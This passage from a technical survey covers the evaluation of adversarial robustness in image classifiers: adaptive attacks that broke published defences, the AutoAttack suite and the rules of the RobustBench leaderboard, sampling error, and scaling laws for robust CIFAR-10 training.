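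A detector by Kevin Roth and colleagues was easy to beat with the right loss. It adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits change in an unusual way. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD produces images that the network is unusually sure about, while Carlini and Wagner's attack produces images unusually close to the decision boundary, so both stand out. Tramèr and colleagues took the logits of an ordinary picture from another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced them:

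minimise ‖logits(x + δ) − logits(ordinary picture)‖².

The detector caught 17% of these attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the loss over the noise, the detector caught none. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over the noise, but they used the standard PGD loss, which still produced images that the classifier labelled with suspiciously high confidence.

An attacker should normally include every part of the defence when computing the attack. Mitali Bafna and colleagues compressed each image before classifying it, to defend against attackers who change a few pixels a lot. They tested the defence only on adversarial examples made for the network without the compression. Since the compression has a usable gradient, Tramèr and colleagues ran an old attack by Carlini and Wagner on the compression and the network together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels per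 MNIST image, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

An attack can sometimes target only part of a defence. A classifier by Yingzhen Li and colleagues combines four terms into a score for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of them varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone cut accuracy to below 5%. This shortcut is safe only if the resulting images are also tested on the complete defence, as they were here.

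Designers also need a strong adaptive attack for training. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, seemed to reach about 50% accuracy when combined with adversarial training. Its designers had used BPDA in both training and testing but had not averaged over the random deletions. With averaging, accuracy fell to 32%, again below adversarial training alone.

### Skill and comparability

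Measured robust accuracy depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the defence. A designer who attacks their own defence badly gets a higher figure, so a defence reported at 50% may be weaker than one reported at 45%. Written rules reduce this problem only partly. Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget for an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, and took the falling curve as evidence that the defence was not masking gradients. But the curve still showed nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is impossible. Tramèr and colleagues removed a numerically unstable calculation from the attack, added repeats and separate target classes, and cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

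The objection applies only to failed attacks, since a successful attack counts however the attacker found it. Adaptive attacks are therefore useful for refuting claims, but they are a poor way to rank the defences that survive.

The website RobustML relied on other researchers to submit evaluations of defences, but according to Croce and colleagues, too few arrived to give an overview of the field. They thought adaptive attacks such as BPDA "can hardly be standardized" and built their leaderboard on AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. To keep its results reliable, they excluded networks with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation loop. These exclusions made the results easier to compare, but they left out many of the defences that most need an adaptive attack.

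*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles attacks from techniques that had worked before, a partial counterexample to Tramèr and colleagues, who had insisted that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, and did about as well or better on the other 14. It automates only part of the work, and people must first discover the techniques it combines.

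## AutoAttack and RobustBench, 2020 onwards

Croce and Hein (2020) had seen that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guidance could get an evaluation wrong, and they wanted a test whose result would not depend on the skill of the person running it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the evaluator nothing to tune. They proposed it as the "minimal test" for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

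### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, chosen by the evaluator. A bad choice can make a model look more robust than it is, as happened with the ensemble by Tianyu Pang and colleagues. Running PGD for longer often doesn't help, because the loss tends to stop rising after a few steps.

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack, adjusts its step size during the attack. Its first steps are twice the perturbation budget, large enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other, so the search covers the whole ball before it narrows to one region. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one as momentum.

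The attack reviews its progress at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these is true:

- the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint;
- the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects a search whose loss keeps rising and falling without reaching a new high. Such a search can still satisfy the 75% rule, for example if its loss repeatedly rises for three steps and drops back on the fourth. After each halving, the search returns to the best image it has found.

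If the loss rises in only 12 of the first 22 steps (55%), the step size falls from 16/255 to 8/255. If the loss then rises in 16 of the next 19 steps (84%), the step size stays at 8/255 until at least step 57. The checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, so a longer run explores for longer, and its loss climbs more slowly at first but ends higher.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. The average gain was small, with accuracy at 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the most successful version of PGD. Auto-PGD's main benefit is that it doesn't need a step size tuned for each classifier. It lost mostly on classifiers with masked gradients, where huge steps throughout the attack worked best.

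### A loss that ignores scale

Very large logits can reduce the gradient of cross-entropy to zero, as they did with defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner's logit loss avoids this, but its size still depends on the size of the logits. Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which does not:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the earlier picture, with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.2 for dog and −1.0 for frog, the loss is −0.8/3.0, or about −0.27. If the logits were 200, 120 and −100, the loss would be −80/300, which is the same value. Adding a constant to every logit also does not change the loss, because the constant cancels in both differences.

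The loss is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right, and positive only when it is wrong. An attacker can raise it most easily by bringing the second-highest class score up to the highest while keeping the third lower, which is also the easiest way to change the classifier's answer.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which replaces the highest other logit with the logit of a chosen class t:

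targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)).

The denominator also has to change. With the original one, a target class in third place would make the numerator and denominator equal, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did.

The choice of loss can greatly change how effective an attack is. A classifier by Matan Atzmon and colleagues labels 81.30% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. With the targeted DLR loss, the same attack reduced it to 41.16%.

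### FAB and Square Attack

The other two attacks in the set already existed. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves toward it. The attack succeeds if the resulting perturbation fits within the budget.

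The original FAB needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much computation and memory with ImageNet's thousand classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted FAB, which considers only the boundary between the correct class and one target. It runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, as does targeted Auto-PGD.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change only if it moves the classifier's scores closer to a misclassification. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

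### Combining the attacks image by image

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and one attack breaks 400 of those and another breaks 350, with 250 in common. Together they break 500, so robust accuracy is 40%, although the attacks would give 50% and 55% separately. In practice, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, which gives the same result with less computation.

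These are results for five CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031:

| Classifier | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
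| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

The attacks gave nearly the same result on the first classifier, whose gradients are good. On k-winners-take-all, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack did better than all the gradient attacks. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks across all the classifiers tested. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, whereas Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was once 89 points behind.

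### The re-evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Of the 49 that make no random choices, all but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their designers had claimed. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than the designers had reported using an attack that took far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

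The results also changed how the defences ranked. Adversarial interpolation, which trains on examples with altered labels, had a claimed robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method. Under AutoAttack, adversarial interpolation fell to 36.45% and Mądry and colleagues' method to 44.04%.

For classifiers with random behaviour, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise makes them fail. In all nine evaluations, they measured lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

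For one MNIST network, AutoAttack's result can be checked against a proven bound. The network's designers had proved that it keeps at least 93.32% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the measurement is at most 0.64 points too high. That is reassuring, but this network was trained to be verifiable, and the robustness of other networks may be harder to measure.

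### The rules of RobustBench

A fixed test invites designers to build defences that happen to defeat it. Croce and colleagues tried to limit this on RobustBench by accepting only classifiers that meet three restrictions:

- The gradient with respect to the image must not be zero in general. Otherwise an evaluator has to fall back on gradient-free attacks, which are weaker, or write a BPDA attack for that defence.
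- The classifier must give the same output each time it sees the same image. If the answer varies, "robust accuracy" no longer has the same meaning, and the gradients are noisy.
- The classifier must not run an optimisation loop to reach its answer, because differentiating through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

These rules keep out some defences that may be sound. Croce and colleagues accept that this biases the leaderboard and have said they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types of defence. They also ask for a public paper and the trained weights, so that they can run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a classifier with its designers' own figures, marked as unverified.

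AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a classifier that follows the rules. The program therefore prints a warning if Square Attack, which runs after the three gradient attacks, lowers accuracy by more than another 0.2 percentage points. On 10,000 images, that means more than 20 that the gradient attacks missed. Such a drop is one of the five warning signs described in 2018, and the leaderboard flags the entry as potentially unreliable.

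The leaderboard also has two columns for robust accuracy. The first gives AutoAttack's figure. The second, "best known robust accuracy", gives the lowest figure from AutoAttack and any other evaluation, including attacks that outsiders submit. "Best" refers to the evaluation, so the lowest figure is the best estimate of a model's robust accuracy.

On 2 April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers at a perturbation size of 8/255. For 16 of them, the lowest known accuracy under any attack was below the accuracy under AutoAttack, and for 11 of those the difference was 0.13 percentage points or less. This suggests that AutoAttack is accurate for most ordinary adversarially trained networks. But for many of the other 82, the two figures may agree only because nobody has tried a stronger attack.

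### Where AutoAttack was too generous

The large differences come from defences that add an unusual component to a network. In the table below, the second column gives the best known accuracy of the same network without the addition, where the leaderboard lists it:

| Classifier | Without the addition | With it: AutoAttack | With it: best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
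| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all, DenseNet-121 | not listed | 18.50% | 7.40% |

In each of the first three rows, the addition seems to help under AutoAttack, but the stronger attack leaves the modified network with lower accuracy than the original. Every figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so this doesn't prove that the additions did harm, but it removes the evidence that they helped.

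*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserted a small filter before each activation function in networks that had already been adversarially trained. The researchers first ran the whole training set through the network to find the mean and standard deviation of each channel, which is one of the grids of numbers a layer produces. The filter replaces any value within a set threshold of its channel's mean with the mean itself and leaves other values unchanged. If the mean is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, then 0.45 and 0.58 both become 0.5, while 0.65 is unchanged. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the picture but that an attacker can exploit them.

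They reported new records under AutoAttack on three datasets. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 59.56% to 62.12%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. But inside the threshold the filter's output is constant, so its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues knew that this would have stopped the network from learning if they had inserted the filter before training. It also hinders an attacker who follows the gradient. Larger values still pass through the filter, so the whole gradient is not zero and the network can meet the first restriction. The lower figures come from Auto-PGD with BPDA, the 2018 method of skipping such a step on the backward pass.

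MeanSparse also did not trigger the warning. The April 2026 leaderboard appears to flag the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all but neither of the MeanSparse networks. Square Attack evidently found too few adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the gradients are reliable.

A neural ODE is a network layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The stable version uses equations whose solutions settle at the same point from slightly different starts, so a small perturbation should die away. This probably also weakens the gradient that an attacker needs. The evaluators got around this problem by running Auto-PGD on the original WideResNet, without the extra layer, and using the resulting images to attack the full model. Together with AutoAttack, this cut accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%.

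Against k-winners-take-all, Square Attack improved on the gradient attacks by more than ten points. When Croce and colleagues ran it 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They added the warning to AutoAttack because of this case. Tramèr and colleagues' attack left 0.16% accuracy on a different network, a ResNet-18, so this network's true accuracy under attack may also be close to zero.

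Anyone quoting the leaderboard has to choose the right column, because the ranking can depend on it. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28%, which is its accuracy under AutoAttack. By best known accuracy, MeanSparse ranks second to the network that Amini and colleagues added it to.

### Imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a correct gradient can still send an attack in the wrong direction. The paper examines the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. An attacker can increase this loss by raising the wrong logit or lowering the correct one, but the two may require opposite changes to the image. If one has a much larger gradient, it determines the attack's direction.

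Their simplest example is an "image" with a single value, which the attacker may change by up to 2 in either direction. At the starting point, moving right lowers the correct logit quickly and the wrong logit slowly, so the margin loss rises. PGD therefore moves right to +2, where the classifier is still correct. Moving left would have succeeded, because the wrong logit overtakes the correct one there. An attack that tried only to raise the wrong logit would have gone left from the start.

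Ma and colleagues turned this into the margin decomposition attack. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the attack optimizes only one of the two logits, switching to the other at the next restart. The remaining 80 steps use the full margin loss.

They suspected label smoothing as a cause. This common training method replaces a label of 100% cat with, say, 50% cat and an even spread over the other classes. The network learns to keep all the wrong logits about equal, which flattens their gradients and leaves the correct logit's in charge. To test the idea, Ma and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with and without it:

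| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| PGD adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| PGD adversarial training, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% |

An evaluator who used only PGD would have credited label smoothing with almost six points of extra robustness. The stronger attack found none.

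AutoAttack handles the problem much better than PGD. Feature scattering, which also uses smoothed labels, had an accuracy of 69.35% under PGD, 42.16% under margin decomposition and 36.65% under AutoAttack. Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with versions of their own. The new set lowered accuracy further on 13 of 17 defences, but by at most 0.40 points. Much of AutoAttack's advantage over PGD seems to come from its targeted attacks, which try to raise one wrong logit at a time. On the feature scattering network, switching Auto-PGD with the DLR loss from untargeted to targeted attacks lowered accuracy from 48.96% to 37.29%.

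### Dummy classes

AutoAttack does far worse against a defence that changes what counts as a wrong answer. Yanyun Wang and colleagues proposed one, called DUCAT, in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024). It doubles the network's last layer to give each real class a matching dummy class, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has twenty logits instead of ten. Training steers clean pictures of cats towards "cat" and attacked pictures of cats towards "dummy cat", and the finished classifier reports both as "cat". The aim is to avoid requiring the network to treat clean and attacked pictures alike, since that requirement might be what lowers its accuracy on clean pictures.

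The defence satisfies all three of RobustBench's restrictions. With PGD adversarial training, it scored 88.81% on clean images and 58.61% under AutoAttack. That matches the best network of similar size on the leaderboard, which needed 100 million synthetic training images.

Yu, Feng and colleagues showed in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (March 2026) why the second figure was so high. AutoAttack searches for a change to the image that puts any other logit above the "cat" logit. The easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", because the network has learned to raise it in response to attacks. The search therefore moves towards "dummy cat", which the classifier still reports as a cat. Tramèr and colleagues would have called this an inconsistent loss.

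To fool this classifier, an attacker has to push both logits below that of some other class:

max(z_cat, z_dummy cat) < highest logit among the other 18.

Yu and colleagues therefore added together a loss for each of the two, with weights of α and 1 − α, where

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c · (z_cat − z_dummy cat))).

The constant c sets how sharply the attack concentrates on the higher logit. With c at 2 and logits of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.5 for "dummy cat", α is about 0.73, so most of the weight goes to "cat" and the rest to "dummy cat". In their tests, this gradual weighting worked better than switching abruptly to the higher logit.

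These are their results at 8/255 for DUCAT combined with three kinds of adversarial training. The longer version of their attack tries each wrong class as a target:

| Dataset and training | Clean | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
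| CIFAR-100, PGD | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 72.29% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

On the first network, the new attack overtook AutoAttack's final result after three steps. The remaining 29.52% is well below the 43.21% that a similar small network reaches with fast adversarial training, so DUCAT did trade robustness for its extra clean accuracy. More computation would not have revealed this, since AutoAttack had already used 4,900 steps by Yu and colleagues' count. Revealing it required reading how the defence works and specifying what would count as a successful attack on it.

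### Sampling error

Test images are a sample of all the images a classifier might meet, so even a perfect attack would give a slightly uncertain figure. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

A robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 0.9 points, which gives a range of roughly 72.8% to 74.6%. With 1,000 images, the margin would be 2.7 points. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for ImageNet, so small differences between defences there mean little.

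Unlike a weak attack, an unlucky or lucky sample can move the figure in either direction.

Two classifiers tested on the same images are easier to compare than the margin of error suggests, because only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong matter. MeanSparse scores 73.10% and its original network 73.71%, a gap of 61 images. If they disagree on 500 images, chance would usually produce a gap of no more than about 44, so 61 would be a real difference. If they disagree on 2,000, chance could produce a gap of up to about 88, which is more than the gap observed. The leaderboard doesn't show the number of disagreements, so a paper that claims a lead of half a point should report it.

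### What a paper should report

A paper should state the dataset, norm, budget and number of test images. The designer should run the unmodified AutoAttack and report the result of each of its four attacks as well as the combined result, since a large disagreement between the attacks is often the first sign of a problem. The paper should also include any warning that AutoAttack prints.

The designer still needs to run the adaptive attack recommended in the 2019 guidance, even if AutoAttack printed no warning, and the headline figure should count only the images that survive both attacks. If the defence adds something to an existing network, the paper should also give the original network's accuracy on the same images and with the same budget. For MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, these figures would have been 73.10% with the addition and 73.71% without it, so the result would not have been announced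 as a record.

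## Gains from more data and computing power, 2019 onwards

AutoAttack gave researchers a common measure, and the CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench shows how much they have gained by it. At 8/255, robust accuracy has risen from 44.04% for a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method to 73.71% for one that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Trainers still solve the min-max problem of 2017 with a few PGD steps per image. Most of the improvement came from more training images, larger networks and more computation:

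| Year | Main change | Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Early stopping | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | Larger network, better tuning | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
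| 2021 | Generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better diffusion model | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Altered architecture | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Better balance of network size and data | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

### Robust overfitting

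Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that too much adversarial training can make a network less robust on test images. Its robust accuracy on these images peaks, often soon after the trainer lowers the learning rate, and then falls, even as the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. They called this robust overfitting. It happens more slowly than the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, and the network keeps much of its robustness.

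The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in the run. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. The trainer sets aside the first 1,024 training images, attacks the network on them with 40-step PGD after every epoch, and keeps the weights with the highest robust accuracy. Using the test images to choose the best of many epochs would inflate the reported robust accuracy.

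Rice, Wong and Kolter's network has slightly higher robust accuracy than the TRADES network, so some of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training may have come from differences in when training stopped. The comparison is rough because the TRADES network is half as wide.

Weight averaging also helps. After every batch, the trainer updates a second copy of the weights:

average ← 0.995 · average + 0.005 · current weights.

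With these numbers, which Bartoldson and colleagues used, a batch's influence on the average halves after about 138 further batches. Each batch contains different images and new perturbations, so each update moves the weights in a partly random direction. Averaging cancels much of this random movement. This averaging added about six points to multi-step PGD training in Pan's experiments.

### Real photographs

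A network overfits less when it has more images to learn from, as the sample-size theory of Schmidt and colleagues would suggest. Yair Carmon and colleagues (2019) took unlabeled photographs from outside CIFAR-10, labeled them with an ordinary classifier, and used them alongside CIFAR-10 for adversarial training. Their network reached 59.53% robust accuracy.

Sven Gowal and colleagues (2020) tuned the training and tried larger networks, both with and without extra photographs. Their entries on RobustBench make it possible to separate the effects:

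- **Tuning.** With extra photographs, their WideResNet-28-10 has 62.76% robust accuracy, 3.2 points more than Carmon and colleagues' network of the same design.
- **Size.** Moving from that network to WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights, added another 3.1 points.
- **Data.** Without the extra photographs, WideResNet-70-16 drops from 65.87% to 57.14%.

Without extra photographs, using a larger network improved the score very little. WideResNet-34-20, already a large network, scored 56.82%, only 0.3 points less than WideResNet-70-16. In April 2026, the best network on the list trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images scored 58.09%, and every network above it used extra images, real or generated.

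### Generated images

In 2021, Gowal and colleagues replaced the extra photographs with 100 million images from a generative model. WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10% robust accuracy, just above the result with real photographs, although its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. A small residual network trained on the same generated images reached 58.50%, more than WideResNet-70-16 had reached when trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

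This is surprising, because the generator learned only from CIFAR-10's training images. But it produces new combinations of what it has learned, and a classifier that rarely trains on the same image twice has little chance to memorise individual images.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect by training the same network for the same number of steps on different mixtures of real and generated images. These are some of their results for a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others:

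| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies measured with it are somewhat too high, but the 17-point gain is far larger than that error. Vision transformers need more data than most networks, so a WideResNet might gain less.

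The quality of the images matters as well as their number. Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) used a better diffusion model and trained WideResNet-70-16 on 50 million images, half as many as Gowal and colleagues had used. Robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points and clean accuracy by 4.5. According to Wu and colleagues, the two groups used the same batch size and number of epochs, so the better images probably explain most of the gain. ShengYun Peng and colleagues (2023) then modified the architecture, kept the number of generated images the same, and gained only 0.4 points.

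### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether scale alone could close the remaining gap. They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images, showing each image about once. The images came from seven versions of three generators, and they deliberately made some versions worse by running fewer denoising steps. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero if the two match. The FIDs ranged from 35.54 for the worst images to 1.65 for the best.

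They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term is a floor that only better images can lower. To convert loss to accuracy, they fitted a straight line:

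accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. A training run takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations. Adversarial training accounts for much of this total, because ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss make each update take about nine times as many operations as an ordinary one.

By this estimate, Zekai Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network, WideResNet-82-8, with 79 million weights rather than 267 million, and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

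The study's best network had 366 million weights and used about 10²¹ operations. It was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with seven generated images for every real CIFAR-10 image. The generated images came from a pool of 300 million. The network has had the best known robust accuracy ever since.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Putting different values into the two formulas shows what further scaling might achieve:

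| Case | Loss | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| The best network: 366 million weights, 500 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.70 | 74% |
| Ten times the weights and ten times the images, same generator | 0.64 | 78% |
| Unlimited weights and images, same generator | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited weights and images, perfect generator | 0.48 | 90% |

A hundredfold increase in computation would therefore add only about four points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would require roughly 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images. Running them would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

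The formula works well when extrapolated modestly beyond the data used to fit it. It fitted two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues had held back. It also predicts about 74% accuracy under attack for their best network, which took roughly six times as much computation as the largest run in the main fit. That network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack usually gives about a point less than the PGD attack used for the formula, so the prediction was about one point too low.

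The choice of formula matters a great deal for a run of 10³⁰ operations, which would be about four billion times larger than that largest run. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law, with no floor, to the lowest loss reached at each level of computation. For 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, it gives a loss of 0.50, already below the floor of about 0.56 in their other two formulas, which give 0.61 and 0.63. On the straight line above, that is the difference between 88% accuracy and about 80%. The three approaches agree much better on how large a network to train than on where progress ends, though Bartoldson and colleagues describe them as broadly in agreement.

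The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weak point. It uses a straight line that matched networks with accuracies up to about 74%. The line must bend somewhere, because it would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero, but no network has yet come close enough to 90% to show where.

The data also come from one family of networks, trained in one way on one dataset, and a different architecture could have a different floor. The formula is good evidence that enlarging the 2024 method would bring small gains and require much more computing power, but much weaker evidence that no method can exceed 90%.

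### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues gave a second reason to expect a ceiling, which is that some attacked images may no longer match their labels. They took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack and showed the attacked versions to three people and to GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images. Each gave a class and a confidence level, either low or high. The people then classified the unaltered versions.

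On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked images right, and each did at least 21% worse than on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 got 44% right. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or about 7% of the test set, were invalid. Most were ambiguous, with no clear object of the labelled class. The other 39% were deceptive, meaning that most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, one picture of a horse came to look like a dog. Tsipras and colleagues had seen something similar when they let attacks on robust networks make larger changes.

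This challenges the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a small picture shows. Yang and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are almost seven times that distance apart, but this does not prove the assumption, because an altered horse can look like a dog without matching any dog in the dataset.

The size of the effect is uncertain. All three people belonged to the research team. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some of the "invalid" images were probably unclear before the attack. But nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, and some of those may be invalid too.

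The human figure of 90.46% is close to the predicted ceiling of 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat each as support for the other. But the ceiling is for a network under an attack designed against it, whereas the people saw images designed to fool a network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that an attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further, so 90.46% is at best an upper bound on human robust accuracy.

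They propose removing invalid images from the test, which would raise their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The score could only go up, because they looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes. Each network would need its own human study, since another network would make different mistakes and AutoAttack would change the images differently. Until someone finds a cheaper way to check the images, the original score is easier to compare across networks, though a perfect score on it may be impossible even for a classifier that labels every image as people would.

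### Claims above 73.71%

This network still ranks first by best known robust accuracy on the April 2026 leaderboard, and MeanSparse is ahead only under AutoAttack. Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July and found no CIFAR-10 entry published after 2024. Two papers claim robust accuracy above 73.71%, but neither result is on the leaderboard.

Wu and colleagues make the more credible claim. They report an accuracy under AutoAttack of 74.97% in their text and 74.94% in their results table, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. Their vision transformer has 302 million weights and was trained on 50 million generated images from Zekai Wang and colleagues. Each image was used about ten times, so counting repeats, the network was trained on as many images as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but far fewer distinct ones. At the speed Wu and colleagues give, the run would have taken about 43 hours on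 a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

Longer training raised the same design's robust accuracy considerably, from 72.17% after 2,000 epochs to 74.94% after 10,000. Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping, so robust overfitting seems to have done little harm with this much data. The transformer has no unusual component that would obstruct a gradient attack, and AutoAttack has usually been accurate for such networks. However, the designers measured the 74.94% themselves, and their lead over Bartoldson and colleagues is about 125 test images.

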